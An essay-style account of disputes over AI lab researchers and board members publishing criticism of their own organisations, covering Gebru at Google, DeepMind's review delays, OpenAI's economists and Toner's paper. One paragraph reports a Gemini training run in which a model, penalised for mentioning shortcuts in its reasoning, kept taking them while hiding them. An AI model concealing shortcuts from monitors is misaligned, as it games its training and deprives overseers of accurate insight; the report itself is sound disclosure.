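# Publishing research critical of one's own AI organisation

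## Who counts as an insider, and three views of what they may publish

AI companies employ many of the people who study how AI systems go wrong. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research arm, said its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in a single year, according to *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. When such research finds fault with the employer's products or conduct, the employer can usually stop the paper, change it or punish its author. The author may also know things that nobody outside the company can find out.

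AI organisations have repeatedly fought with insiders over what they may publish. Google and the researcher Timnit Gebru parted ways in 2020 over a paper on the harms of language models. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, clashed with board member Helen Toner over a paper she had co-written. Disputes in 2025 and 2026 concerned contracts and confidential information as well as review before publication.

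An insider here is someone with a formal tie to the organisation they write about. Most are employees. Some are board members, who govern the organisation and can usually hire or fire its chief executive. Others are contracted evaluators, who work for an independent body that has agreed terms with a lab to test its models or examine its conduct. An academic who subscribes to a chatbot and writes a critical paper about it is not an insider, however well informed. Former employees no longer have a formal tie, but some of their duties continue after they leave.

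### The restraints

Employees mostly encounter pre-publication review, in which the organisation checks a manuscript before its author may submit or release it. Review is only a procedure, so an employer can judge manuscripts by almost any standard.

A confidentiality duty is more definite. It forbids an insider to disclose the organisation's secret information, whether or not the disclosure is critical, so even a flattering paper breaches it by revealing the design of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticism of the organisation, even when the criticism reveals nothing secret. The flattering paper does not breach this clause, but a scathing paper based on public data does, although it complies with the confidentiality duty.

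Board members owe a duty of loyalty, which legally requires them to put the organisation's interests, or a nonprofit's mission, before their own. A public attack on the organisation looks like an obvious problem for a director of an ordinary company, but much less so for a director of a nonprofit whose mission is safe AI, because the criticism might serve the mission while hurting the organisation.

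What an evaluator may publish depends almost entirely on the contract, especially on whether the lab has editorial control, meaning the power to change or block a text. A lab has this control if the evaluator needs its consent to publish, even if the lab never refuses, but not if it only reads a draft and points out mistakes.

The threat of dismissal or its equivalent backs all of these. A board member can lose their seat, and an evaluator can lose access to the next model. The threat can work even if nobody carries it out, because a researcher who expects trouble may pick a different topic, leaving no rejected manuscript to argue about.

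### A critical manuscript goes through review

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company finds that its chatbot gets drug doses wrong more often when patients write in Spanish than in English, and that a fix the company advertised in the spring barely helped. She writes this up for a conference. Companies handle such drafts differently, but a typical review has five steps: submission, a research check, a legal and patent check, a communications check and a decision.

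At submission, the researcher describes her subject and gives the deadline, and the subject can already affect how difficult approval will be. Under a policy Google introduced in 2020, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of "sensitive topics", including the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. An objection at this stage can only be about the topic, because nobody has yet checked whether the results are accurate.

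Next, other researchers read the draft for mistakes. They might object that 300 test questions are too few, or that she tested an old version of the model. A good journal reviewer would raise the same objections about accuracy. But a colleague might also ask her to discuss the improvements the company is working on, which is harder to classify. Leaving out a published fix that halves the errors would mislead readers, but discussing improvements that are still only plans just makes the company look better. Google's complaint about Gebru's paper was ambiguous in this way. Dean said that the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts under way to address them. Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper* reports that Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, responded that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and never for the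 quality of the literature review. That is one researcher's experience, but it shows why people ask whether a company applies a quality check to every paper or only to the awkward ones.

The legal and patent check looks for trade secrets, inventions the company has not yet patented, and personal data. Accuracy doesn't matter here either, since disclosing a trade secret is damaging precisely because the secret is true. Most people accept that a company may cut a secret, but lawyers can also object to sentences that contain none, such as a remark that wrong doses might expose the company to lawsuits. Something like this happened at Google in 2020. Researchers had found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. According to a person familiar with the matter, a draft described how this could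 infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers, the authors removed the discussion of legal risks, and Google published the rest, including the technical finding.

The communications check is almost by definition about message, because press officers are not especially qualified to judge a sample size. They might ask our researcher to drop the name of the product, or to call the failures "opportunities for improvement". At Google, a senior manager told the writers of a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors then removed all references to Google products, including a mention of YouTube in a draft. In the draft they had also raised concerns that such systems promote disinformation and unfair results, while in the published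 version they wrote that the systems can promote accurate information and fairness. The authors may have changed their minds about the evidence, but the correspondence that Reuters saw suggests the changes were about tone.

Finally, someone decides whether to approve the paper, approve it with changes, delay it or refuse it. Delay deserves more attention than it gets, because a company can delay a paper without objecting to anything in it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had begun to hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the passage). According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers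 also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to hide its own faults would have had no reason to hold back the second kind, so the motive was probably wider than suppressing criticism. Whatever the motive, if the company replaces the chatbot during a six-month delay, our researcher's paper will describe a product nobody uses.

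### Two models from outside the industry

Other institutions have dealt with this problem for longer. The US Central Intelligence Agency is a useful example because it has better reasons for secrecy than almost any company and also has a written rule about criticism.

Anyone who signs the CIA's secrecy agreement must, for life, submit for review anything they intend to publish about intelligence. Under the CIA's *AR 6-2 Agency Prepublication Review of Certain Material Prepared for Public Dissemination* (2010), a review board reads a former officer's manuscript "solely to determine whether it contains any classified information". The board may not refuse permission solely because the material embarrasses or criticises the agency. A former officer can write that an operation was a disgrace, so long as the text does not reveal classified facts about it. The author has to submit the draft before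 showing it to a publisher or even a co-author, since anyone with both the draft and the approved text could see what the agency had cut.

The regulation set a general limit of 30 days, with longer for complicated books. An author who gets a refusal can send more material and ask the board to reconsider, and then has 30 days to appeal to the agency's Associate Deputy Director. The appeal goes back to the departments that objected, then to the agency's lawyers, and then to the Associate Deputy Director for a final decision. All of them work for the CIA. The regulation calls for "best efforts" to finish the appeal within another 30 days. When board members disagree, the text stays unapproved, and if nobody takes the dispute higher in time, the view of the department whose information is at stake prevails.

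The generous rule applies only to former staff, which matters to anyone proposing it as a model for AI companies. For serving officers, the same regulation required a manager's agreement and let the agency refuse anything that could impair their work, interfere with the CIA's functions or harm foreign relations. It treated nearly all personal writing by serving officers on current intelligence matters as interference, except for coursework.

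The CIA's current public guidance, *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, still describes review as a search for classified information, but it no longer gives the 30-day figure. Manuscripts may now take "from days to months", and even a résumé may take months. Bailey, in the *National Security Law Journal*, found the rules across US agencies overbroad and inconsistent, and called for a published standard, separate tracks for current and former employees, and a proper appeals process at every agency. So even the model that AI critics might envy is slow, and the agency decides cases in which it has an interest.

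In medicine, drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs and have an obvious interest in whether bad results appear. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has no power over the companies, but its members decide what their journals print, so it directs its guidance at authors. In the wording before its latest revision, ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* told authors to avoid agreements with sponsors that interfere with their access to the data, or with their ability to publish "independently when and where they choose". That includes agreements that let a sponsor delay a paper as well as those that let it block one. Journals may ask to see the agreement in confidence. Each article should also state the sponsor's role in the study and the writing, and any restrictions on submitting the report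 for publication.

In January 2026, the ICMJE revised its guidance on sponsor agreements and academic freedom. It also added a section on data, under which agreements for sponsored research should expressly give authors access to the data behind the results (ICMJE, 2026).

This guidance is for authors and editors, and sponsors still write restrictive contracts. A 2026 trial protocol, *Investigation of Vaccine-Induced Immune Response After Vaccination Against Respiratory Viruses*, makes everything the study produces confidential until the results are published, and investigators need the sponsor's written approval to disclose any of it earlier. The protocol doesn't ban publication, since it commits the study to a published article, but it gives the sponsor much of the control over timing.

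The medical model fits AI companies imperfectly because their researchers work for the sponsor, while a university doctor has a separate employer. The disclosure rule would still carry over easily. The paper on Spanish drug doses would state that the company's communications staff had reviewed the text and asked for changes, and readers could decide how much that mattered.

### Three views

On one view, an organisation may decide what appears under its name or draws on its information. One argument is that the company paid for the work, and readers will treat a paper with its name on it as partly its own statement. A better argument is that companies let researchers see unreleased models and internal failure reports because they control what is made public. Without that control, they might stop hiring people who write embarrassing papers, or stop showing them anything, rather than publish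 those papers. An internal critic who can't publish but can get a product fixed may do more good than an outside one who can publish but has no inside information.

A disclaimer is a simple remedy for the part of the argument about the name, and the CIA requires its authors to include one. But in the 2010 regulation the agency also held that a disclaimer is not enough for serving officers, because people would still reasonably question the agency's objectivity. A company could say much the same about its staff. The part about information is stronger, but it doesn't apply to a critical paper that uses only public data.

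The opposite view is that insiders must be free to publish criticism, because they see the risks first and the public bears them. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru, said in 2020 that if the company can forbid publication for reasons unrelated to high-quality peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship".

The case is stronger for the whole published record than for a single paper. Suppose a company's researchers complete twenty studies of its products, and ten find a serious fault. The company's reviewers approve all ten favourable papers but only two of the critical ones. Readers then see a serious fault reported in two of twelve papers, about 17%, when the true figure is half, even if all twelve papers are flawless. Readers who know about this filtering also have to discount the honest favourable papers.

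A problem with this view is that some disclosures harm the public as well as the company, such as a paper that shows how to strip the safeguards from a model. Insiders can also be wrong, and their mistakes carry more authority than an outsider's would. Hardly anyone would defend a right to publish everything, and if there are exceptions, someone has to judge them.

The third view is that review may remove secrets and errors but not criticism, under written rules and with an independent appeal. This is attractive because the company can still protect everything it has a good claim to. A reviewer who wants a sentence removed has to name the secret it reveals or the mistake it contains, and a third party can check. The communications team may read the paper and prepare its response, but may not edit the paper. If an intelligence service can promise its former officers that it won't block a text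 merely for being embarrassing, it is hard to see why an AI company couldn't do the same.

The weak point is that "errors" can be read broadly. The request to mention the company's improvements could pass as a correction, and a reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion can always find something missing from its literature review. Written rules can reduce this problem but not eliminate it, so authors would depend mainly on the appeal. Neither older model offers much to copy here, because the CIA's appeal is internal and medical editors get involved only once an author has a manuscript to submit. An appeal body for AI papers would need people who understand the research, are allowed to see the secrets and don't depend on the company. It would also have to decide quickly, or the company could keep a paper unpublished by delaying.

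### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether company reviewers judge a paper's quality, as people who trust them tend to believe, or its message. This question was central to Gebru's dispute with Google and to later complaints from economists at OpenAI. If reviewers mostly catch mistakes, even a strong believer in free publication loses little by submitting to review. But if they mostly protect the company, the third view's exception for "errors" becomes a loophole for suppressing criticism.

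Altman's objection to Toner's paper raised the question of whether a governing role requires public restraint. An employee can say that she speaks only for herself. That is harder for a director, who can vote to remove the chief executive and whose criticism regulators and investors may take as a signal from the board. But a director of a nonprofit may have a duty to the mission that no employee has. None of the three views settles the question alone, since all of them take the employee as their usual case.

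The last question is how much secrecy an AI organisation needs. Some of what labs protect could be dangerous if misused, some is commercially valuable, and some is merely unflattering. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former scientists told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had tightened its vetting to protect its competitive edge. Commercial advantage is a normal reason for a business to keep information secret, but it is a weaker reason than national security. Yet the CIA, which has national security to protect, applies a narrower test to what its former staff publish than a company does when it edits for tone.

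### Leaving in order to publish

An insider who finds the terms unacceptable can resign. Defenders of company control cite this option, since nobody has to work at an AI lab. Miles Brundage took it in October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI. He had led policy research there, then advised the executives and the board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

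Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that, by Brundage's account, OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Brundage's own essay, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, is milder. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its outputs were reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He had not always agreed with the company's stance on review. He also thought it reasonable for industry to have some constraints, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, "but for me the constraints have become too much". He didn't describe any paper being blocked or any finding he was made to delete. The essay therefore supports the claim that review had become a heavy burden, but doesn't show that OpenAI censored criticism.

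Publishing was only one of Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

The essay is itself a minor piece of insider criticism. Brundage published it two days before his last day at OpenAI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. Altman was among those who had commented on drafts, and OpenAI's spokesperson wished Brundage well. A company can evidently tolerate a broad judgement that also covers all its rivals, but a paper with measurements of a particular product might have been received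 differently.

Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems by leaving, though he thought the public record was enough to justify urgency. He also expected to share findings faster and to be believed more readily, because people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. The trade-off is worse for research that depends on internal data, because what a person knows on leaving goes out of date and resigning does not cancel a confidentiality duty.

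OpenAI offered to support his new work with funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept. He wrote that even without editorial control, such support "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence".

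## Whether internal review checks quality or protects the company

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru is unusually well documented, because several emails leaked and both sides gave their reasons. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. Bender hadn't, so the two wrote a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and a graduate student.

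The title "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" presents a language model as a statistical mimic that, like a parrot, doesn't understand what it repeats. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* summarises the four risks in the draft. Training large models uses a lot of energy and money, so the benefits go mostly to rich organisations while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. The training text contains racist and sexist language, and there is too much of it for anyone to check. Research on ever larger models also draws effort away from systems that might understand language or need less data, and the fluent text these models produce easily misleads people.

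*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* surveyed published work, with 128 references, and reported no new experiments. An academic who saw the submitted paper called it "middle of the road", according to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. But Google had a stake in the subject. Its language model, BERT, helped run its search engine, and the paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, adds that BERT ran best on processors available only to Google's cloud customers, so the company gained when other firms built on it.

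### Approval, then an order to withdraw

Gebru told Google's communications department about the project, as well as Jeff Dean, the head of research, who replied that it was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". According to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits of having a seat at the table*, she submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and had approval a day later. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) puts the first approval, by a subject expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, in September. Gebru and her co-authors then sent the paper to a conference on fairness and technology.

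In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive above Bengio, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. By Gebru's account, Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several Google colleagues, and gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia said product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. According to Gebru's notes, the only public account of the document's contents, the unnamed reviewers proposed no specific edits. They complained that the authors treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru wrote a six-page answer and asked how she could revise the paper.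 In her next email, as Simonite describes it, Kacholia asked Gebru to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove the Google affiliations.

On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise she would leave after making sure her team could cope. Kacholia refused the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately.

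Google called this accepting a resignation, and Gebru called it a firing. Google's description has some basis, because she had said she would leave if Google turned her down. But she had proposed to leave later, on a date to be agreed, and Google chose the date alone. Vice reported that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that California law treats workers as fired if they give a future leaving date and their employer dismisses them at once. Gebru had not named a date, so the rule as Vice described it doesn't fit her case exactly.

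### Dean's case and the team's reply

Dean defended the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full. He wrote that Google required two weeks for review, but the paper was shared only one day before its deadline, then approved and submitted before the reviewers had responded. He said a team from several departments later found that it "ignored too much relevant research". By his account, the paper discussed the environmental cost of large models but disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency, and it raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent research on reducing it. Dean added that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her co-authors, and that reviewers often asked for changes or judged a paper unsuitable. He thought Google's review should be as rigorous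 as a journal's.

Gebru's colleagues answered the point about timing with figures from Google's own review system. In a letter published by the staff group Google Walkout for Real Change, they wrote that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. They also wrote that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the paper before it entered the approval system. If the figures are right, Google seldom enforced its two-week rule, and lateness alone can't explain what happened to this paper. The figures don't prove that the paper's message was the reason, though, because a manager who usually overlooks lateness may still object to a late paper that is poor.

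On the missing research, MIT Technology Review found that the paper did cite several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their bias, and argued that these did not go far enough. The authors' disagreement with Dean was therefore partly about how much weight the newer work deserved, which researchers normally argue about in print. Bender said she was very open to adding references and pointed out that the conference would review the paper thoroughly. Academic peer review exists partly to catch missing citations, and authors normally respond by adding them. According to the team's letter, the final version was not due for more than a month.

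The biggest weakness in Dean's case seems to be that even if he was right about every omission, that would only justify asking for a revision, and Gebru had asked to make one. A journal can reject a paper outright, as Dean's comparison implies, but it normally sends the author written reasons, and the author can take the paper elsewhere.

The option of removing the Google employees' names is also hard to explain as quality control, because the paper would have appeared with the same gaps. It makes more sense if Google was worried about being associated with the work. That worry could still have been about standards, since a company may reasonably want its name only on good research, but removing the names would have protected Google's reputation rather than the paper's readers.

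The reviewers' other complaints, as Gebru recorded them, were mostly about message. They objected that the paper painted too bleak a picture, but apparently identified no false statement that made it so. The authors could at least have tested the claim that Google's own products avoided the problems, if anyone had given them the evidence.

Nobody has established who first objected. Simonite reports two explanations besides Dean's, both from people around the company. One is that Google was protecting a technology with commercial potential. The other is that rival internal teams on responsible AI thought Gebru's group was encroaching on their work. One employee who knew the review process said research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising.

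### The email about diversity

Gebru sent a second email on 1 December, to an internal list for women in Google's AI research group. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference, complained that leaders had no incentive to hire women, and suggested looking for ways to pressure the company from outside. Without naming her paper, she also described the order to retract it as "silencing marginalized voices".

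Kacholia cited this email as a reason for ending Gebru's employment immediately, writing that parts of it were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Dean told staff he felt badly that hundreds of them had received a message telling them to stop work on diversity programmes. The email may well explain why Google didn't let Gebru work out a leaving date, but not the order to withdraw the paper, which came more than a week earlier.

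However, Gebru's earlier disputes with management might have influenced how Google handled the paper. Google told Simonite that managers had withheld details of the feedback partly because they feared Gebru would spread it inside the company. Other Google researchers said that AI papers often met internal objections, which authors could usually resolve. Gebru got little chance to do so. She told NPR (2020) that Google "could have had a much better outcome through dialogue".

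### Publication, Mitchell's dismissal and the new rules

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021. Its four named authors included Gebru and Bender, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The acceptance makes it harder to believe that the paper was too poor to revise, though it doesn't refute Dean, since a company may set a higher bar than a conference.

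By then Google had fired Mitchell too. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, because she thought discrimination had played a part in Gebru's exit. Google suspended her in January and fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. Fortune (2021) quotes its statement that she had removed "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Google's stated reason was a breach of confidentiality rather than the publication of a critical paper, though the dispute over her firing grew out of the dispute over the paper.

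Google also reviewed its handling of Gebru's exit. Dean apologised that the company had not shown more sensitivity, and said that executives' performance reviews would now take account of progress on diversity. In February 2021 managers promised staff that approval would be smoother and more consistent by the middle of the year, with a questionnaire to help researchers judge a project's risk in advance. That would have dealt with some of the confusion over timing. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The announced changes did not give authors the right to see the objections or to appeal.

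Google lost considerable credibility. The conference dropped it as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support the argument that Google could police itself.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google had tightened its review before Gebru's paper existed. Three employees told Dave and Dastin, the Reuters reporters who revealed the "sensitive topics" policy, that it began in June 2020. The policy added a round of scrutiny to a standard review that looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. On an internal page, Google explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. At least two of those four concerns have little to do with a study's accuracy. The reporters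 could not find out whether Gebru's paper had gone through the extra round.

They did find three papers in which reviewers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. Two were the studies of recommendation systems and of models that reproduce their training text, and the third was on understanding a foreign language. A source said the third paper's authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes at reviewers' request. They still wrote in the published version that they had needed to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so an attentive reader could work out that the product made errors.

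Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally about company lawyers' changes to a paper on language models, apparently the one about reproduced text. Carlini wrote that the lawyers had played down the problems and removed references to Google's own technology, and likened this to "Big Brother stepping in". This is better evidence than the Gebru case because it involves no disputed resignation or angry email to colleagues. Google let the paper through, so its quality was presumably acceptable, and the reported edits made it less critical.

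### DeepMind and commercial secrecy

The *Financial Times*'s April 2025 report on Google DeepMind describes a review with a more openly commercial purpose. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that, besides the six-month delay for "strategic" papers, some papers could not be published at all, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models. A current researcher quoted by Slashdot could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and competitors including OpenAI built their products on it.

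A company can have a good reason to withhold a paper critical of itself even if the paper is entirely correct, so asking only whether reviewers check quality or protect the company's message leaves out a large part of what they do. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies keeping research private that they might once have shared.

The need for secrecy doesn't account for everything DeepMind reportedly held back. A result showing that Gemini does worse than a rival gives competitors little technical help, particularly if they can run the same test themselves. The *Financial Times* also reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper on security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block such papers, and that its policy was to give the affected company time to fix the flaws before publishing.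 That is a legitimate reason for delay, and it ends when the flaw is fixed. DeepMind said its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

### OpenAI's economists

At OpenAI the complaints concerned research on jobs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become more guarded about publishing its economists' negative findings, and that at least two employees had left over it. One was Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises his parting message as a complaint that the team was essentially functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm. WIRED described the message more mildly, saying Cunningham saw a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm.

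Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it was itself putting AI into the world, so it should build solutions as well as point out problems. A company spokesperson told WIRED that the economists did rigorous work to help the public understand AI's effects, including where disruption might arise.

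Kwon's argument is reasonable as advice about what a company should do, but it would cause trouble as a rule for publication, because an economist can measure how many jobs are disappearing without knowing how to replace them. Requiring a solution before publication would delay findings about the worst problems the longest. Kwon didn't propose such a rule. The reports do not identify a particular paper that OpenAI refused to release, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers had objected to a paper's methods.

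The reporting lines give some support to Cunningham. According to Gizmodo, the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who was known for political damage control. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The finding may be sound, but a team that reports to the person responsible for the company's political interests will have trouble convincing people that it would have published the opposite result as readily. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI a year earlier, had also complained of constraints on publishing.

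### Bad news that labs publish themselves

Labs do publish findings that reflect badly on them. In October 2026 Google described a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the mistake had made the model's misbehaviour harder to see.

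An older example is OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, then the company's only commercial product. The paper included a substantial section on bias and environmental harm. Kahn notes that Gebru and her co-authors raised some of the same problems a few months later, and that OpenAI arguably had at least as much financial reason as Google to play them down.

So neither the subject of a finding nor its seriousness decides whether a company will publish it. The finding about reproduced personal data is arguably more alarming than anything in a survey of existing literature, yet Google let it through without the legal discussion. The disputes over the other papers were also often about what a fault implied for the business: that a named product made mistakes, that Gemini was behind a competitor, or that the industry should reconsider building larger models. The Argon account has no such implication.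 It also supports one of Google's own safety practices, since Google gave the mistake as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's section on harms likewise appeared in a paper announcing an impressive new system.

An episode from Gebru's previous job doesn't fit this pattern. In 2018, while she worked in a research group at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, published a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Products from companies including IBM and Microsoft were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. The study named Microsoft's product and publicly embarrassed the company, and Gebru had given her bosses little warning. A product manager questioned her about it, but she faced no other consequences, and the lab put a *New York Times* article about the findings on its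 homepage.

Simonite attributes this to Microsoft's habit of keeping its research division fairly isolated from the business. At Google, product leaders were apparently among those who objected to Gebru's paper. If that is the main difference, a paper's content matters less than whether people responsible for the product can stop it. However, Microsoft probably had less money at stake in face analysis than Google had in search, so it risked less by tolerating criticism.

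Papers that nobody complains about would provide better evidence. If reviewers regularly asked for flattering studies to discuss known harms, it would be much easier to believe that they told Gebru to discuss known remedies for the sake of balance. No such request has come up in these disputes, but researchers who are happy with their reviewers have little reason to talk to journalists. In April 2021 some founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics proposed that industry researchers disclose who vetted their work and how. If researchers did this for every paper, outsiders could compare how reviewers treat favourable and critical work.

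## Whether a board member may publish criticism of the company

Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2021, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI policy and national security. Companies review papers by their employees, but she was not an employee of OpenAI. In October 2023, CSET published "Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals", which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. Within weeks, she and three other directors fired Sam Altman.

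### Costly signals, and the passage on OpenAI

Most of the paper is about governments. The authors asked how policymakers can tell what others intend to do with AI, given that anyone can announce good intentions. They recommended looking for costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down or break a promise. A lab risks very little by saying it takes safety seriously. A promise that outsiders will test every new model before release is better evidence of what the lab intends, because it can be caught and embarrassed if it skips a test.

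*Decoding Intentions* called this kind of public commitment "tying hands". It distinguished three other kinds of signal by when their costs arise and whether the sender can recover them. Sunk costs come at the start, as when a company builds an expensive testing facility. Installment costs come later, as with repeated checks on an AI system. Reducible costs, such as investment in models that are easier to understand, also come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them over time.

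Two of the paper's three case studies cover military AI and governments' promotion of AI that respects human rights. The third covers companies that release large language models, with OpenAI and Anthropic as its two main examples.

The OpenAI example was the "system card" for GPT-4, a document setting out the model's risks. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers had received it well, but that it had done less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They acknowledged that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous preview, built on a model that customers were already using. But its success made competitors hurry. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. They thought this looked strikingly like the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.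 They also mentioned that others had criticised OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who label data, and users' tricks for getting round safety controls.

The authors judged Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, more favourably. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. They wrote that this showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", and they counted the revenue it gave up as an installment cost.

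An outsider could have written all of this from public information. The paper described the picture of OpenAI as "muddled", which is mild criticism, but its authors clearly thought OpenAI's main rival had behaved better.

### From complaint to firing

Altman told Toner that she had harmed the company, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. In an email to colleagues, which *The New York Times* obtained and Futurism quotes, he wrote that he and Toner disagreed about "the damage of all this", and that "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." He thought the paper was especially dangerous because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI's handling of data.

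Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She told the board that she had not expected a wider audience and wished she had phrased things better, and she later apologised for not anticipating how people might read it. By these accounts, she did not retract the paper's argument.

Altman then tried to get Toner off the board. *CEO of the Year 2023* (Bajekal, 2023) reports, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that he falsely told one director that another wanted her removed immediately. The director who supposedly wanted this was apparently Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. McCauley testified in 2026 about Altman misleading the board, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the claim about her intentions as a lie.

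A person familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in how he tried to remove a director, but denied trying to manipulate the board. According to California Insider, Altman testified in 2026 that "I was not trying to deceive the board", and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors fired Altman: Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. People close to the board attributed this to legal and confidentiality constraints. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Sutskever changed sides, and within five days the board had agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. Sutskever also lost his,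 which Altman confirmed in a post reported by Fortune (2023). D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

Toner kept her job at CSET and has since become its head, as ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* reports. OpenAI could take away only her board seat, whereas Gebru's employer could end both her job and her access to the company's research.

### The paper's part in the firing

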